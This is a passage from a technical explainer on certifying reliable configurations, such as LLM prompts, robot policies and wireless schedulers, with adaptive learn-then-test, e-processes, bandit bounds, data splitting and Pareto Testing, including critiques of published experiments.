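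The last row needs more labels than uniform testing. Engineers who want the e-BH guarantee may well end up there, because using each email in only one round is the cleanest way to keep it. They can avoid the extra labels by running all the prompts in each round. Xu and colleagues call this the streaming setting, in which every test case gives a result for every arm and the tester decides only when to stop.

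Running all the prompts on every email can even shorten the wait for the first certificate. If ten of the 20 prompts have a risk of 0.1 and their errors are independent, there is about a two in three chance that at least one of them reaches a wealth of 200 by email 66. Prompts for the same model tend to fail on the same emails, which lowers that chance, but the first certificate still can't come later than it would for any one prompt run alone on the same emails.

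Farzaneh and Simeone present adaptive and sequential testing as a way to reduce the labelling budget. For written replies that is right. With an answer key, only early stopping reduces the number of labels, and it takes the count from 200 to about 144 at best. Zecchin and colleagues state their savings in testing rounds, and a round in their method can cover one configuration or several, on shared or separate data. A saving in rounds therefore needs converting before it says anything about labels or computing. (Labels that a model writes are a further way to cut the cost, which a later section covers.)

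When each round takes time, the number of rounds matters as well as the number of evaluations. The uniform schedule finishes after 144 rounds and the one-at-a-time schedule after 340, so a team that can run 20 prompts in parallel gets its answer sooner with the uniform schedule, even though it uses more evaluations.

### What the theorems say about the saving

The examples so far use particular risks and a particular dropping rule. Bandit theorems are more general, but their results are in terms of evaluations, not labels, and most leave out constant factors.

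Jamieson and Jain compare their adaptive algorithm with uniform sampling for a tester who wants to find nearly all the good arms, or every one. Let $K$ be the number of arms, $m$ the number of good ones and $\Delta$ the gap between the baseline and the worst good arm. To find nearly all of them under FDR control, their algorithm needs on the order of $K/\Delta^2$ samples, and uniform sampling needs at least the order of $K\log(K/m)/\Delta^2$. To find every one under FWER control, the algorithm needs

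$$\frac{(K-m)\log m + m\log(K-m)}{\Delta^2},$$

and uniform sampling needs $K\log K/\Delta^2$. These are the values in units of $1/\Delta^2$:

| Goal | 10 good among 1,000, adaptive | 10 good among 1,000, uniform | 10 good among 20, adaptive | 10 good among 20, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all, FDR | 1,000 | 4,600 | 20 | 14 |
| Every one, FWER | 2,300 | 6,900 | 46 | 60 |

With 1,000 candidates and few good ones, the adaptive method reduces the data needed by a factor of about three to five. With 20 candidates, half of them good, the formulas for the two methods differ by less than the constant factors they omit, so they don't guarantee a saving.

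The saving is only a logarithmic factor in the worst case, where every bad arm sits exactly at the baseline. To find every good arm, the tester then has to sample each bad arm about as often as the hardest good arm to tell them apart. Jamieson and Jain also prove a version in which the number of samples a bad arm needs falls with the square of its distance from the worst good arm. If the worst reliable prompt has a risk of 0.1, a prompt with a risk of 0.5 is four times as far away as one with a risk of 0.2, and takes about a sixteenth of the tests.

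Xu and colleagues prove the same bound, up to constants, when e-processes replace p-values, so in theory e-processes simplify the FDR proof without requiring extra samples. Their result requires independent arms, one arm per round and the upper-confidence-bound policy of Jamieson and Jain, so it doesn't cover the epsilon-greedy rule. Right-or-wrong scores meet its condition on the size of the noise, but testing prompts on the same emails violates the independence assumption. For other settings, they say the number of samples depends on too many details for a general guarantee. The FDR guarantee still holds in those settings.

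Engineers who need a few reliable prompts and not all of them are closer to the problem of good-arm identification. Kano, Honda and colleagues (2017), in *Good Arm Identification via Bandit Feedback*, study an agent that reports each good arm as soon as it is confident. Their algorithm keeps pulling the arm that currently looks best, with a modest bonus for arms it has pulled less often. For scores of 0 or 1, the expected number of samples until it has reported $\lambda$ good arms is on the order of

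$$\frac{\lambda\log(1/\delta) + (K-\lambda)\log\log(1/\delta) + K\log(K/\Delta)}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is now roughly the smallest gap in the problem, counting both the gap between each arm and the threshold and half the gap between neighbouring arms.

The first term is the testing needed for the certificates, and the other two are the testing needed for exploration. The error level $\delta$ hardly affects exploration. In the prompt example, lowering $\delta$ from 0.1 to 0.001 adds about 126 tests for a certified prompt with a risk of 0.1, but the engineers have no reason to test the bad prompts more.

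Kano and colleagues also prove a lower bound, in which the same divergence $h$ appears. If $m$ arms are equally good, it says that finding one of them takes at least

$$\frac{\log\big(1/(2\delta)\big) - m}{h(r,\alpha)}$$

samples on average. For one good prompt with a risk of 0.1 and an error level of 0.1, this gives 17, far below 144, and for two or more good prompts it is negative. The bound becomes informative only at very small error levels.

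The gap between 17 and 144 arises mostly because this bound ignores the number of candidates. The extra data required by the Bonferroni correction can still be unavoidable. If all 20 prompts had risks just above the limit, a procedure that treats them alike and certifies at most one could certify each with probability at most 0.005, because the 20 probabilities must add up to no more than 0.1. When one prompt is good and the other 19 are at the limit, the information argument of Agrawal and colleagues applies to the good prompt at a level of 0.005 and gives 144 again.

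### No reliable candidate

If all 20 prompts have a risk of 0.3, no policy can produce a valid certificate except by luck. Adaptive learn-then-test has no rule for concluding that all the candidates are bad, so it runs until $t_{\max}$. With a limit of 4,000 evaluations, it uses exactly as many as the fixed design.

The engineers can give up sooner, since they may stop at any time. Dropping every prompt whose wealth falls to 0.1 would end the run after about 420 evaluations. But dropping a prompt doesn't prove that it is bad, because the same rule with a bet of 0.625 would also drop about three in four prompts with a risk of 0.15, even though those prompts are reliable.

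To prove that none of the prompts is reliable, the engineers have to bet in the other direction, that each prompt is worse than the limit. They would need about 82 emails per prompt, or 1,600 evaluations in all. They can test each prompt at the full level of 0.1, because the conclusion "all are bad" is wrong only if some particular reliable prompt has failed its test, but they can't skip any prompt. *Multi-thresholding* algorithms have the same limitation. *Multi-thresholding Good Arm Identification with Bandit Feedback* (2025) bounds the expected stopping time by a sum over all the arms when none of them is good.

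### Every candidate close to the limit

When the best prompts have a risk of 0.18, concentrating on one of them still takes far fewer evaluations than testing all 20, about 4,130 compared with 82,600. Few teams would run that many in either case. With a budget of 4,000 evaluations, an adaptive run will most likely end without a certificate, in which case early stopping saves nothing.

Dismissing weak prompts is slow here too. The ideal bet for a risk of 0.18 is only 0.125, and with that bet, the wealth of a prompt with a risk of 0.22 takes about 600 emails to fall to 0.1.

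The formula increasingly underestimates the required sample size as the gap closes. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, for most risks very close to the limit, a test that doesn't know the risk in advance needs more samples by a factor on the order of $\log\log(1/h)$. Even without that factor, certifying a prompt with a risk of 0.1999 would take about 170 million emails, so improving the prompts is a better use of resources.

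### A demand for every reliable prompt

One prompt that is only just reliable can account for most of the evaluations. If 11 prompts have a risk of 0.1 and a twelfth has a risk of 0.18, certifying the first 11 takes about 1,600 evaluations in total, and certifying the twelfth takes 4,130. Because the engineers don't know in advance which of the remaining prompts is reliable, they also have to keep testing the unreliable ones.

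FDR control reduces the number of evaluations needed to certify a long list of prompts, provided that the prompts are comfortably reliable. Certifying ten prompts with a risk of 0.1 takes about 1,440 evaluations under Bonferroni. Under e-BH, each of the ten needs a wealth of only 20 in the end, so the total is about 820 evaluations if they are tested side by side and about 1,030 if they are certified one after another. This saving comes from the weaker guarantee, so uniform testing with e-BH would get it too.

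### Late or batched results

The theorems of Jamieson and Jain assume that the tester sees each result before choosing the next arm. Human graders seldom return judgements one at a time. If they return them all in a single batch, the engineers have to decide the whole allocation in advance, and the adaptive method becomes a uniform test with a less powerful statistic.

Testing in two or three batches recovers much of the lost savings. Suppose the graders return their scores once a week, and one prompt has a risk of 0.1 while the other 19 have a risk of 0.3. In the first week the engineers send the graders 20 replies from each prompt, or 400 in all. A typical bad prompt then has a wealth of about 0.08, and the good one has about 2. One of the bad prompts may have been lucky, so in the second week the engineers send about 125 more replies from each of the two or three leaders. The total is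 then between 650 and 775 judgements, which is twice what the fully sequential schedule needs and about a quarter of what uniform testing needs. If the good prompt is unlucky, the test will need a third week.

Testing in batches also uses more emails, because the engineers can't stop partway through a batch. They can still compute the wealth email by email after a batch arrives, with bets that use only earlier results, and the prompt is still certified if the wealth reached 200 at any point. But with batches of 100 for a single prompt, the average number of emails used rises from 144 to nearly 200, the size of the fixed test.

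## What the experiments measured

The savings calculated so far come from formulas and invented risk values. Researchers have also run adaptive learn-then-test on three kinds of real candidates: control policies for a simulated robot, prompts for a language model, and schedulers for a wireless network. Osvaldo Simeone, one of the method's three inventors, is an author of every paper that reports these experiments.

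### Robot policies

Zecchin and colleagues trained 20 policies for Half Cheetah, the simulated running robot on which they also compared betting strategies. The policies learned from recorded data with the TD3+BC algorithm, which pushes a policy towards actions with a high predicted reward while keeping it close to the recorded behaviour. A hyperparameter sets the balance between these two aims. Each policy used a different value of it, evenly spaced from 0.25 to 5.

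In each testing round, one of 20 policies runs for one episode. The required average reward is again 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, the error level is 0.1 and the budget is 5,000 rounds. The experiment compared epsilon-greedy choice, with values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.25 to 0.95, against random choice, which gives every policy the same chance in each round. The learn-then-test baseline also chooses at random, but it reports results only after round 5,000.

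Under FWER control, random choice ended with a TPR of 0.32. TPR rose as $\varepsilon$ fell, reaching 0.85 at $\varepsilon = 0.25$. Under FDR control, it rose from 0.40 to 0.85.

Random choice gives each policy about 250 episodes, which is enough for about a third of the reliable policies to get a Bonferroni certificate. A policy that needs 500 episodes would require a budget of 10,000 rounds under random choice. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$, at least 3,750 of the 5,000 rounds go to whichever uncertified policy has the largest wealth, so the slower policies get their 500 episodes after the easier ones are certified.

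FDR control helped random choice and made no difference at $\varepsilon = 0.25$. This fits how e-BH works, because greedy testing raises the wealths one at a time. The last 15% of the reliable policies may also be too close to 0.57 for either rule to certify in 5,000 rounds.

The experiments also tested the guarantee by varying the permitted error level at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and measuring how often the procedure certified bad policies. Both the FWER and the FDR stayed below the permitted level throughout.

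A policy can have a good average reward and still do very badly in a few episodes. In a second version of the experiment, a policy counted as reliable only if its reward was above 0.57 in at least 90% of episodes. The adaptive method certified up to 75% of the policies that met this requirement, and learn-then-test certified none.

This requirement scores each episode as a pass or a fail and limits the failure rate to 0.1, so testing takes many episodes. A policy that fails in 5% of its episodes needs about 317 of them on average to reach a wealth of 200, even with the ideal bet. Choosing policies at random provides an average of only 250 episodes per policy in 5,000 rounds.

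### Prompts

For the language-model experiment, Zecchin and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write candidate prompts and tested them on a smaller model, Llama 3 8B. The tasks come from an instruction-induction dataset of small text problems, such as naming the larger of two animals, adding two numbers or making a noun plural. They scored each answer as right or wrong and set the risk limit at 0.2 and the error level at 0.1.

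At $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the adaptive method found half of the reliable prompts within 1,000 rounds, while random choice found less than 10%. At the end of testing, learn-then-test had less than half the true positive rate of the adaptive method.

A round in these experiments is one run of the language model on one example, so the saving is in model runs. Each example has an answer key that can score every prompt, so choosing prompts adaptively saves no labels. The paper doesn't report how many distinct examples the testers used.

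The results varied a lot between tasks. Under FWER control, the best TPR was close to 1 for finding rhymes, but only about 0.3 for picking animals out of a list, writing numbers as words and forming plurals. Learn-then-test returned an empty set on many tasks. On English-to-Spanish translation, no method certified any prompt under either error criterion.

The averages cover only tasks whose final certified set was not empty. Zecchin and colleagues list ten such tasks, including the translation task, even though its TPR is zero throughout. So it is unclear whether the averages cover nine tasks or ten. They don't report how many tasks they tried, how many candidate prompts each task had, or what share of those prompts was reliable.

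Leaving out tasks without a reliable prompt is reasonable for the TPR, which is a fraction of the reliable prompts and is undefined when there are none. It's less reasonable for judging how many evaluations adaptive testing saves, because both methods use their whole budget on those tasks and the saving is zero. Engineers don't know beforehand whether a new task has a reliable prompt.

Both Llama models date from 2024. A current model would probably add two numbers correctly under almost any sensible prompt, so nearly all the candidates would be good and the adaptive method would help much less.

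### Shorter prompts

Zecchin and colleagues then imitated a developer who deploys the shortest certified prompt. With 2,000 rounds of testing, the adaptive method returned shorter prompts than learn-then-test at every accuracy requirement they tried, and did so on all ten tasks. (Some translation prompts evidently passed at looser requirements than 80% accuracy.)

The scoring rule exaggerates the difference between methods, at least in the single-task results. When a method certifies nothing, its score is the length of the longest candidate. Suppose the longest candidate has length 50, and a method certifies a prompt of length 35 in half its runs and nothing in the rest. Its average score is 42.5, though every prompt it returned had length 35. The comparison therefore reflects both how short the certified prompts are and how often a method certifies one.

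The experiment measured prompt length, which affects the cost of running the model. It gives no evidence that the chosen prompts were more accurate, although Zecchin and colleagues describe the outcome in a blog post as "fewer evaluations, higher-quality prompts".

### Wireless schedulers

The wireless experiment had 75 base station configurations and a budget of 4,000 rounds. The tester deployed the certified configuration with the lowest energy-delay product, and the adaptive method ended with much lower energy-delay products than learn-then-test. In a variant with a budget of 1,000 rounds, a configuration only had to be energy-efficient enough, and the tester picked the certified configuration with the shortest delay. The adaptive method also did better in this variant.

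These budgets are tight for a random tester. Divided among 75 configurations, 4,000 rounds give each about 53 episodes, and 1,000 rounds give each about 13. With 75 candidates and an error level of 0.1, the Bonferroni threshold is a wealth of 750. To reach it in 13 episodes, the wealth has to grow by about 65% per episode. A developer who had to use a fixed design would cut the list first rather than spread 1,000 episodes over 75 candidates.

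In *Conformal Calibration*, the same three researchers used a scheduler with two settings, one for fairness between users and one for transmission power. The scheduler had to keep the average delay of high-priority users below a limit. With the same amount of data, learn-then-test chose configurations with much higher energy-delay products than the adaptive method did, and it couldn't certify any configuration for delay limits below 7 milliseconds. The adaptive method certified some, so such configurations existed, but learn-then-test had too little data on each one to certify it.

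Farzaneh and Simeone ran the most carefully described test, with 200 repetitions. They tuned a learned scheduler by comparing 20 settings of the four weights that control its behaviour. A limit of 10 milliseconds on the average delay again became a risk limit of 0.5. The bet was always 1.5, three quarters of the maximum, and the budget was 2,000 rounds.

The paper reports that the adaptive method, at $\varepsilon = 0.25$, needed about 150 rounds under FDR control and about 335 under FWER control to reach half of learn-then-test's final TPR. It adds that learn-then-test needs all 2,000 rounds to reach the same level, which would make the saving about thirteenfold under FDR control and sixfold under FWER control.

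That comparison measures the time to reach half of the final total against the length of a test planned to reach all of it. Suppose four configurations are reliable, with steady delays of 5, 7, 8 and 9 milliseconds. At a bet of 1.5, they need 17, 27, 38 and 74 episodes to reach a wealth of 200. A tester who chooses at random among 20 candidates would certify them at around rounds 340, 540, 760 and 1,480. Two of the four are certified by round 540, so engineers who wanted only half could have planned a fixed test of 540 rounds. Compared with that shorter test, a saving that looked sixfold could be less than twofold.

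### Reading early and choosing well

Learn-then-test has a TPR of zero until its budget runs out, so any chart of TPR against rounds makes it look worse than it is. The random-choice curve is a fairer comparison. Random choice uses the same e-processes as the adaptive method and lets the tester read out a valid certified set after every round, but it picks candidates without using the results. At the final round it has the same TPR as learn-then-test, because Zecchin and colleagues give both methods the same evidence.

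The gap between learn-then-test and the random-choice curve is thus the gain from reading out early, and the gap between the random-choice curve and the epsilon-greedy curve is the gain from choosing well:

| TPR | Learn-then-test | Random choice, read at any time | Epsilon-greedy, $\varepsilon = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot policies, FWER, round 5,000 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| Robot policies, FDR, round 5,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
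| Prompts, round 1,000 | 0 | under 0.10 | 0.50 |

For the robot policies, all of the gain at round 5,000 comes from choosing well which configurations to test. For the prompts, reading the results early accounts for less than 0.10 of the 0.50 gain, and even that depends on the budget the engineers planned. If they had planned a fixed test of 1,000 rounds, learn-then-test would have given a result at round 1,000 with the same TPR as the random-choice curve.

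Reading results early is still useful to engineers who can't tell beforehand how many rounds they need. The published curves don't measure this benefit, because they show the average TPR for each round and not the round at which a tester would have stopped.

In the robot experiment, the epsilon-greedy rule improves on random choice by skipping policies that already have a certificate and by concentrating tests on the leader. Most of the improvement must come from concentrating on the leader. At a TPR of 0.32, random choice has certified at most about a third of the 20 policies, so at most about a third of its rounds go to policies that no longer need testing, and only near the end. In Farzaneh and Simeone's experiment, all the rules draw only from uncertified configurations, including the one they label learn-then-test, so the comparison isolates the effect of concentration.

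None of the experiments stops at the first certificate, the case that should need the least data. The papers run each method to a fixed budget and report the share of reliable candidates found, so they don't show how long a run takes to produce its first certificate or how much that time varies.

### Is the baseline too weak?

Zecchin and colleagues compute learn-then-test's p-values from the same e-processes that the adaptive method uses. This isolates the effect of choosing adaptively, but a developer wouldn't run learn-then-test this way. When the sample size is fixed in advance, there's no reason to give up statistical power for evidence that stays valid when checked early.

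With right-or-wrong scores on 100 emails, the exact binomial test certifies a prompt with a true risk of 0.1 about 45% of the time when it is one of 20 candidates. Betting 0.625 on each email certifies it only about 30% of the time, so ordinary learn-then-test would probably have done better than the published baseline in the prompt experiment.

The robot experiment with pass-or-fail episodes shows the same thing. With 250 episodes, the exact binomial test allows 13 failures, so it would certify a policy with a 5% failure rate about 63% of the time, compared with about 40% for betting. If the reliable policies had failure rates near 5%, the finding that learn-then-test certifies nothing would reflect its p-values more than its fixed schedule.

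For the average rewards, the comparison probably goes the other way. Suppose a policy's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1 between episodes. After 250 episodes, the policy needs a measured reward of at least about 0.66 to be certified with the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value, the usual choice in learn-then-test. With betting, about 0.60 is typically enough, because the bets can be large when the rewards vary little. A developer who used the standard p-value would then have certified fewer policies than the published baseline did. Farzaneh and Simeone describe p-values that take the variance into account, which would remove most of this disadvantage.

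The baseline is too weak in some tasks and too strong in others, so measuring the size of the gain would require rerunning the experiments with the best fixed-sample test for each task. The gaps are wide enough, though, that the adaptive method almost certainly does better. It found five times as many reliable prompts as random choice within 1,000 rounds, and a sharper p-value that raises 30% to 45% would not close that gap.

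Other omissions favour the adaptive method more. The experiments did not include versions of learn-then-test that use a good order for fixed-sequence testing or drop candidates with little chance of passing early, though both are valid with ordinary p-values.

Zecchin and colleagues say their method matches the performance of learn-then-test with "only a fraction of the testing rounds". In the text, they compare TPRs after equal numbers of rounds and don't state that fraction for any experiment. In their slides for the 2025 conference, they claim that the method substantially reduces the evaluation needed in many applications, compared with non-adaptive strategies. The evidence supports this for the only non-adaptive strategy they tested, which chooses at random and spreads testing evenly across a list of candidates.

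### Evidence from other groups

As of December 2026, no independent replication of these experiments appears to have been published. *Conformal Calibration* and Farzaneh and Simeone's monograph later used the method, but both come from the same circle of researchers and concern wireless networks.

The closest thing to an outside check is the work of Lin and colleagues, statisticians at the University of Pennsylvania. They use the same ingredients as adaptive learn-then-test, a product of bets for each candidate and e-BH to certify, though they don't run the method itself. They compare three ways of choosing what to test next: uniformly among the uncertified candidates, by largest wealth, and by their own rule, which uses random draws around each candidate's average log-growth.

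The simulations used 50 hypotheses, each with a 10% chance of being a real effect, and the effects differed in size. Each setting ran 500 times at an FDR level of 0.05. The proposed rule did much better than uniform choice on all four kinds of simulated data, and its lead over the greedy rule grew with the budget.

They also tested the rules on 140 jokes that readers had rated from −10 to 10. The task was to find the jokes with a negative average rating. They used half of each joke's ratings to decide which jokes truly had a negative average, and sampled from the other half during the test. Their rule found more of these jokes than either alternative for the same number of ratings, and the false discovery rate stayed below the target of 0.1.

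The last experiment tests for watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that a language model can leave in its text. Each run had 500 streams of text, about a fifth of them watermarked, and measured data use by the number of tokens read. The greedy rule led at first because it quickly certified the most obvious cases. It then lost ground because it favors the streams with the largest wealth and reads few tokens from the harder ones.

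These results make it more believable that choosing by evidence saves data, because a separate group found the same saving on data from other fields. They are also relevant to the choice of $\varepsilon$, for which Zecchin and colleagues tried no value below 0.25. The watermark result suggests that a purely greedy tester would do well when a few certificates are enough, and worse when the goal is to find every reliable candidate.

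## Searching first and certifying afterwards on fresh data

The adaptive experiments all began with a fixed list of candidates, and the test had to cover the whole list. Engineers often have more candidates than any test can cover. A compressed language model may have three thresholds with 20 values each, which makes 8,000 configurations, and the number of possible prompts is unlimited. Another approach is to search freely on one part of the data, keep a short list, and certify that list on data the search never used.

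### What ordinary search guarantees

Bayesian optimization suits configurations that take a lot of time or compute to evaluate. The engineers try a few at random and fit a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that estimates the error of every untried configuration and the uncertainty of each estimate. An acquisition function then picks the next configuration, balancing low predicted error against high uncertainty. The engineers add the result, refit the model and repeat until the budget runs out.

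Successive halving uses fewer evaluations on configurations that look poor. Jamieson and Talwalkar applied it to hyperparameters in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015). The tester divides the evaluations equally among the rounds, and each round's evaluations equally among the remaining configurations, then drops the worse half after each round. With 16 prompts and 1,600 evaluations, there are four rounds of 400. All 16 prompts get 25 emails, the best eight get 50 more, the best four get another 100, and the last two get another 200.

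The tester has to decide at the start whether to try many configurations briefly or a few thoroughly. Hyperband (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) avoids this decision by running several versions of successive halving. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives an example where each configuration can receive up to 81 units of training and each round keeps the best third. The five versions start with 81, 34, 15, 8 and 5 configurations. The first gives each configuration one unit to start, and the last gives each the full 81. Li and colleagues found Hyperband 5 to 30 times faster than popular Bayesian optimization methods on a range of deep-learning and kernel-based problems.

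Successive halving and Hyperband return a configuration close to the best available, given enough budget and some assumptions about the losses. As Farzaneh and Simeone point out, this guarantee doesn't bound the risk of the chosen configuration. If all 16 prompts have a risk of 0.3, successive halving returns a prompt with a risk of 0.3.

Search can also end with a worse configuration than it started with. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed search runs from seven large benchmark studies. They looked for runs in which the final choice had a better validation score than an earlier choice but a higher error on separate test data. They excluded the 38.5% of runs in which the search barely improved on its starting point. About 60% of the remaining runs didn't show this pattern, but in about 10% the final choice was worse than the default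 or the first configuration tried.

### Splitting the data

Suppose the engineers have 160 labelled emails. They put 60 in a search file and 100 in a certification file. They can do anything they like with the search file, including trying 500 prompts, reading the errors and rewriting the best prompt. Then they freeze one prompt and run it on the 100 certification emails.

Those 100 emails had no influence on the choice, so the engineers can test the prompt as if it had been the only candidate. It passes if its p-value is at most 0.1, with no correction for the 499 prompts they rejected. With the exact binomial p-value, that allows up to 14 errors. A careless search may produce a prompt that fails the test, but it doesn't weaken the certificate.

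Decisions made before certification must not use the certification data. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) applies this rule to a model that may decline to answer. The protocol splits the data into training, tuning and certification parts, and the rule for when to answer may depend only on the first two.

If the prompt fails, the engineers can't revise it and test it again on the same 100 emails. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) addresses this problem in controller design by setting a maximum number of attempts, dividing the allowed error probability equally among them, and generating a new validation set for each. The search has to reach the most conservative setting by the last attempt.

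The paper finds that dividing the error probability has little effect, but with 100 emails the effect is noticeable. If the engineers allow three attempts, each attempt is tested at a level of 0.033, and a prompt passes with at most 12 errors instead of 14. For a prompt with a true risk of 0.1, the chance of passing an attempt falls from 93% to 80%. Each new attempt also requires another 100 labels.

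*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives an error bound that holds for all the candidate models simultaneously, so the same data can be used for fine-tuning, selection and certification without splitting it. The bound loosens with the number of bits needed to describe the chosen model. Recording a choice among 20 configurations takes 5 bits, and in bounds of this type each bit loosens the bound about as much as halving the error level. Those 5 bits therefore loosen it about as much as a Bonferroni correction for 32 candidates, and describing the fine-tuned model loosens it further.

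### The label budget of one split

Suppose one good prompt has a risk of 0.1, 19 bad ones have a risk of 0.3, and their errors are independent. If the engineers run all 20 on the 60 search emails and keep the prompt with the fewest errors, they pick the good one about 97% of the time. It then passes the test on 100 emails 93% of the time, so the procedure succeeds in about 90% of runs.

The search takes $20 \times 60 = 1{,}200$ evaluations and the test takes 100. The engineers can cut the search to 800 evaluations by dropping the worse half of the prompts after 20 emails, which adds less than one percentage point to the chance of losing the good prompt. This is how the split compares with the schedules worked out earlier:

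| Method | Labels if one answer key scores every prompt | Evaluations, or labels if each output needs its own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 prompts on a fixed sample, with Bonferroni | 200 | 4,000 |
| Search on 60 emails, then test one prompt on 100 | 160 | 1,300 |
| The same, dropping half the prompts after 20 emails | 160 | 900 |
| Betting on one prompt at a time | 144 on average | 340 on average |

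Adaptive testing needs the least data here because every evaluation of the good prompt counts towards its certificate. In the split design, the 60 emails used to evaluate the good prompt during the search help identify it but don't count towards its certificate.

The comparison depends on the number of candidates. For 6,480 configurations, the Bonferroni threshold is a wealth of 64,800, and a configuration with a risk of 0.1 needs about 300 emails on average to reach it. A final test of one chosen configuration still takes 100 emails. But the search file needs more than 60 emails, because some of several thousand bad configurations will look good on so few.

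### Pareto Testing

Engineers usually want a configuration that is cheap as well as reliable. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, combined splitting with a search for good trade-offs. With one risk limit and one cost to minimize, the method works like this:

1. Measure the error and the cost of the configurations on the search data.
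2. Discard every configuration that another one beats on both counts. The rest form the Pareto frontier.
3. Order the frontier by p-value, computed on the search data, from smallest to largest.
4. Test the configurations in that order on the certification data, each at the full error level, and stop at the first failure.
5. Deploy the cheapest configuration that passed.

Suppose the engineers have six prompts, 100 search emails and 100 certification emails, and want the shortest reliable prompt:

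| Prompt | Length in words | Errors in search | Errors in certification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 420 | 6 | 7 | Certified |
| B | 300 | 8 | 9 | Certified |
| C | 310 | 11 | not run | Discarded, because B is shorter and more accurate |
| D | 150 | 12 | 13 | Certified |
| E | 90 | 17 | 18 | Fails, so testing stops |
| F | 160 | 19 | not run | Discarded, because D is shorter and more accurate |

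They deploy prompt D. Along the frontier, shorter prompts always make more errors, so the test starts with long, accurate prompts and moves towards short, risky ones. The last prompt to pass is the shortest certified one.

The p-values from the search data determine only the order in which the prompts are tested. The certificate uses new p-values from the certification data, so the proof for fixed-sequence testing applies and the FWER is controlled. The engineers may therefore choose any certified prompt, or alternate between several at random, since a mixture of reliable prompts is also reliable.

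Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues tested the method on BERT-base, a language model with 12 layers. Three thresholds determined which parts of the input the model dropped, how early it could stop computing, and which attention heads it left out. They tried 6,480 combinations on text-classification tasks, with between 3,400 and 10,000 calibration examples per task. The risk was the loss of accuracy compared with the full model, and the error level was 0.1. With accuracy loss limited to 0.05, the certified models reduced computation by these factors, averaged over 10 random splits:

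| Task | Order by p-value alone | Graph over the grid of thresholds | Pareto Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 2.38 | 2.89 | 3.00 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1.99 | 4.45 | 4.82 |
| QNLI (question–answer pairs) | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 2.15 | 2.16 | 2.18 |

The gain over ordering by p-value alone is large on film reviews and negligible on duplicate questions. That ordering ignores computation, so when several configurations have similar accuracy, the tester may certify those that need more computation and fail before reaching those that need less.

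They also tried skipping the certification step and choosing the cheapest configuration that met the limit on accuracy loss on the data. On the question–answer task, the chosen configuration's true accuracy loss exceeded the limit in more than 10% of 100 splits. The same happened when they required each configuration to have a p-value below 0.1 but did not correct for testing thousands of them.

### Several requirements at once

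The email engineers may have a second requirement, for example that at most 5% of the model's outputs have a broken format. A prompt is then unreliable if it fails either requirement, so the null hypothesis for prompt $k$ is

$$H_k:\; R_l(\lambda_k) > \alpha_l \ \text{ for at least one requirement } l.$$

The engineers compute a p-value for each requirement and use the largest. If prompt $k$ is unreliable, it fails a requirement. The largest p-value can be below 0.1 only if the p-value for that requirement is too, which happens at most 10% of the time. With e-values, they use the smallest, as Zecchin and colleagues did for their base station configurations. Either way, they don't have to divide the error level among the requirements.

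A prompt with 8 wrong answers in 100 emails has an exact binomial p-value of about 0.0009 for the accuracy limit. If it also breaks the format once, its p-value for the format limit is 0.037. The combined p-value is 0.037, low enough to pass a test at level 0.1 but not at the Bonferroni level of 0.005.

The strictest requirement largely determines how much data the engineers need. Even a prompt that never breaks the format needs 104 emails to reach a p-value of 0.005 for the 5% limit, because $0.95^{104}$ is the first power of 0.95 below 0.005. Betting also needs 104 emails, because each correctly formatted email multiplies the wealth by at most $1/0.95$. Each added requirement also gives a reliable prompt another chance to fail by bad luck.

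Farzaneh and Simeone tested what happens when a certificate leaves out one requirement. They tuned a wireless scheduler that had to keep the average packet delay below 10 milliseconds for one class of users and below 12 milliseconds for another. Learn-then-test with only the 10-millisecond limit chose configurations that broke the other limit in 83 of 100 random splits. With only the 12-millisecond limit, it chose configurations that broke the 10-millisecond limit in 87 splits. Pareto Testing with the combined p-value kept both delays within their limits at the required error level.

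### Searching only where the test can pass

Pareto Testing searches for the entire frontier, but the configurations at its two ends are of little use. At one end, error is very low and configurations are likely to pass the test, but they use too much compute. At the other, they use little compute but have high error and will fail. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization*, calculate in advance which part of the frontier is worth searching.

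With $m$ certification examples, the simple Hoeffding p-value lets a configuration pass only if its measured error is at most

$$\alpha^{\max} = \alpha - \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

For a risk limit of 0.05, an error level of 0.1 and 5,000 certification examples, this is about 0.035. The ideal configuration has a true risk just under that value. The engineers see only its measured error on $k$ search examples, so they search a region around $\alpha^{\max}$:

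$$\alpha^{\max} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta')}{2k}}.$$

The constant $\delta'$ sets the width of the region but does not affect the guarantee. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues set it to 0.0001 and found that other values made little difference. Their experiments use tighter versions of both formulas, based on the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound.

For the email prompts, 1,000 search emails and 1,000 certification emails give a region from about 0.10 to 0.23. With 60 search emails and 100 certification emails, the region is 0 to 0.37, which excludes almost nothing. The calculation is therefore most useful to engineers who have thousands of labels but can try only a few configurations.

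Inside the region, the method uses a form of Bayesian optimization with one Gaussian process for each quantity. It scores each untried configuration by how much that configuration is predicted to extend the frontier within the region. The score is zero if the configuration's predicted risk is above the upper edge. It is also zero if the configuration costs more than one whose predicted risk is below the lower edge, since the engineers could use that safer one instead. The engineers then certify the best candidates as in Pareto Testing.

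In one experiment, Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues pruned BERT-base for news classification, using 2,500 examples to search and 2,500 to certify. They tried 50 configurations, 30 chosen at random and 20 by the guided search. The certified models needed about as little computation as those found by trying all 6,480 combinations. The search took 125,000 model runs instead of 16.2 million, but both approaches used the same 5,000 labels.

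### Testing along a graph

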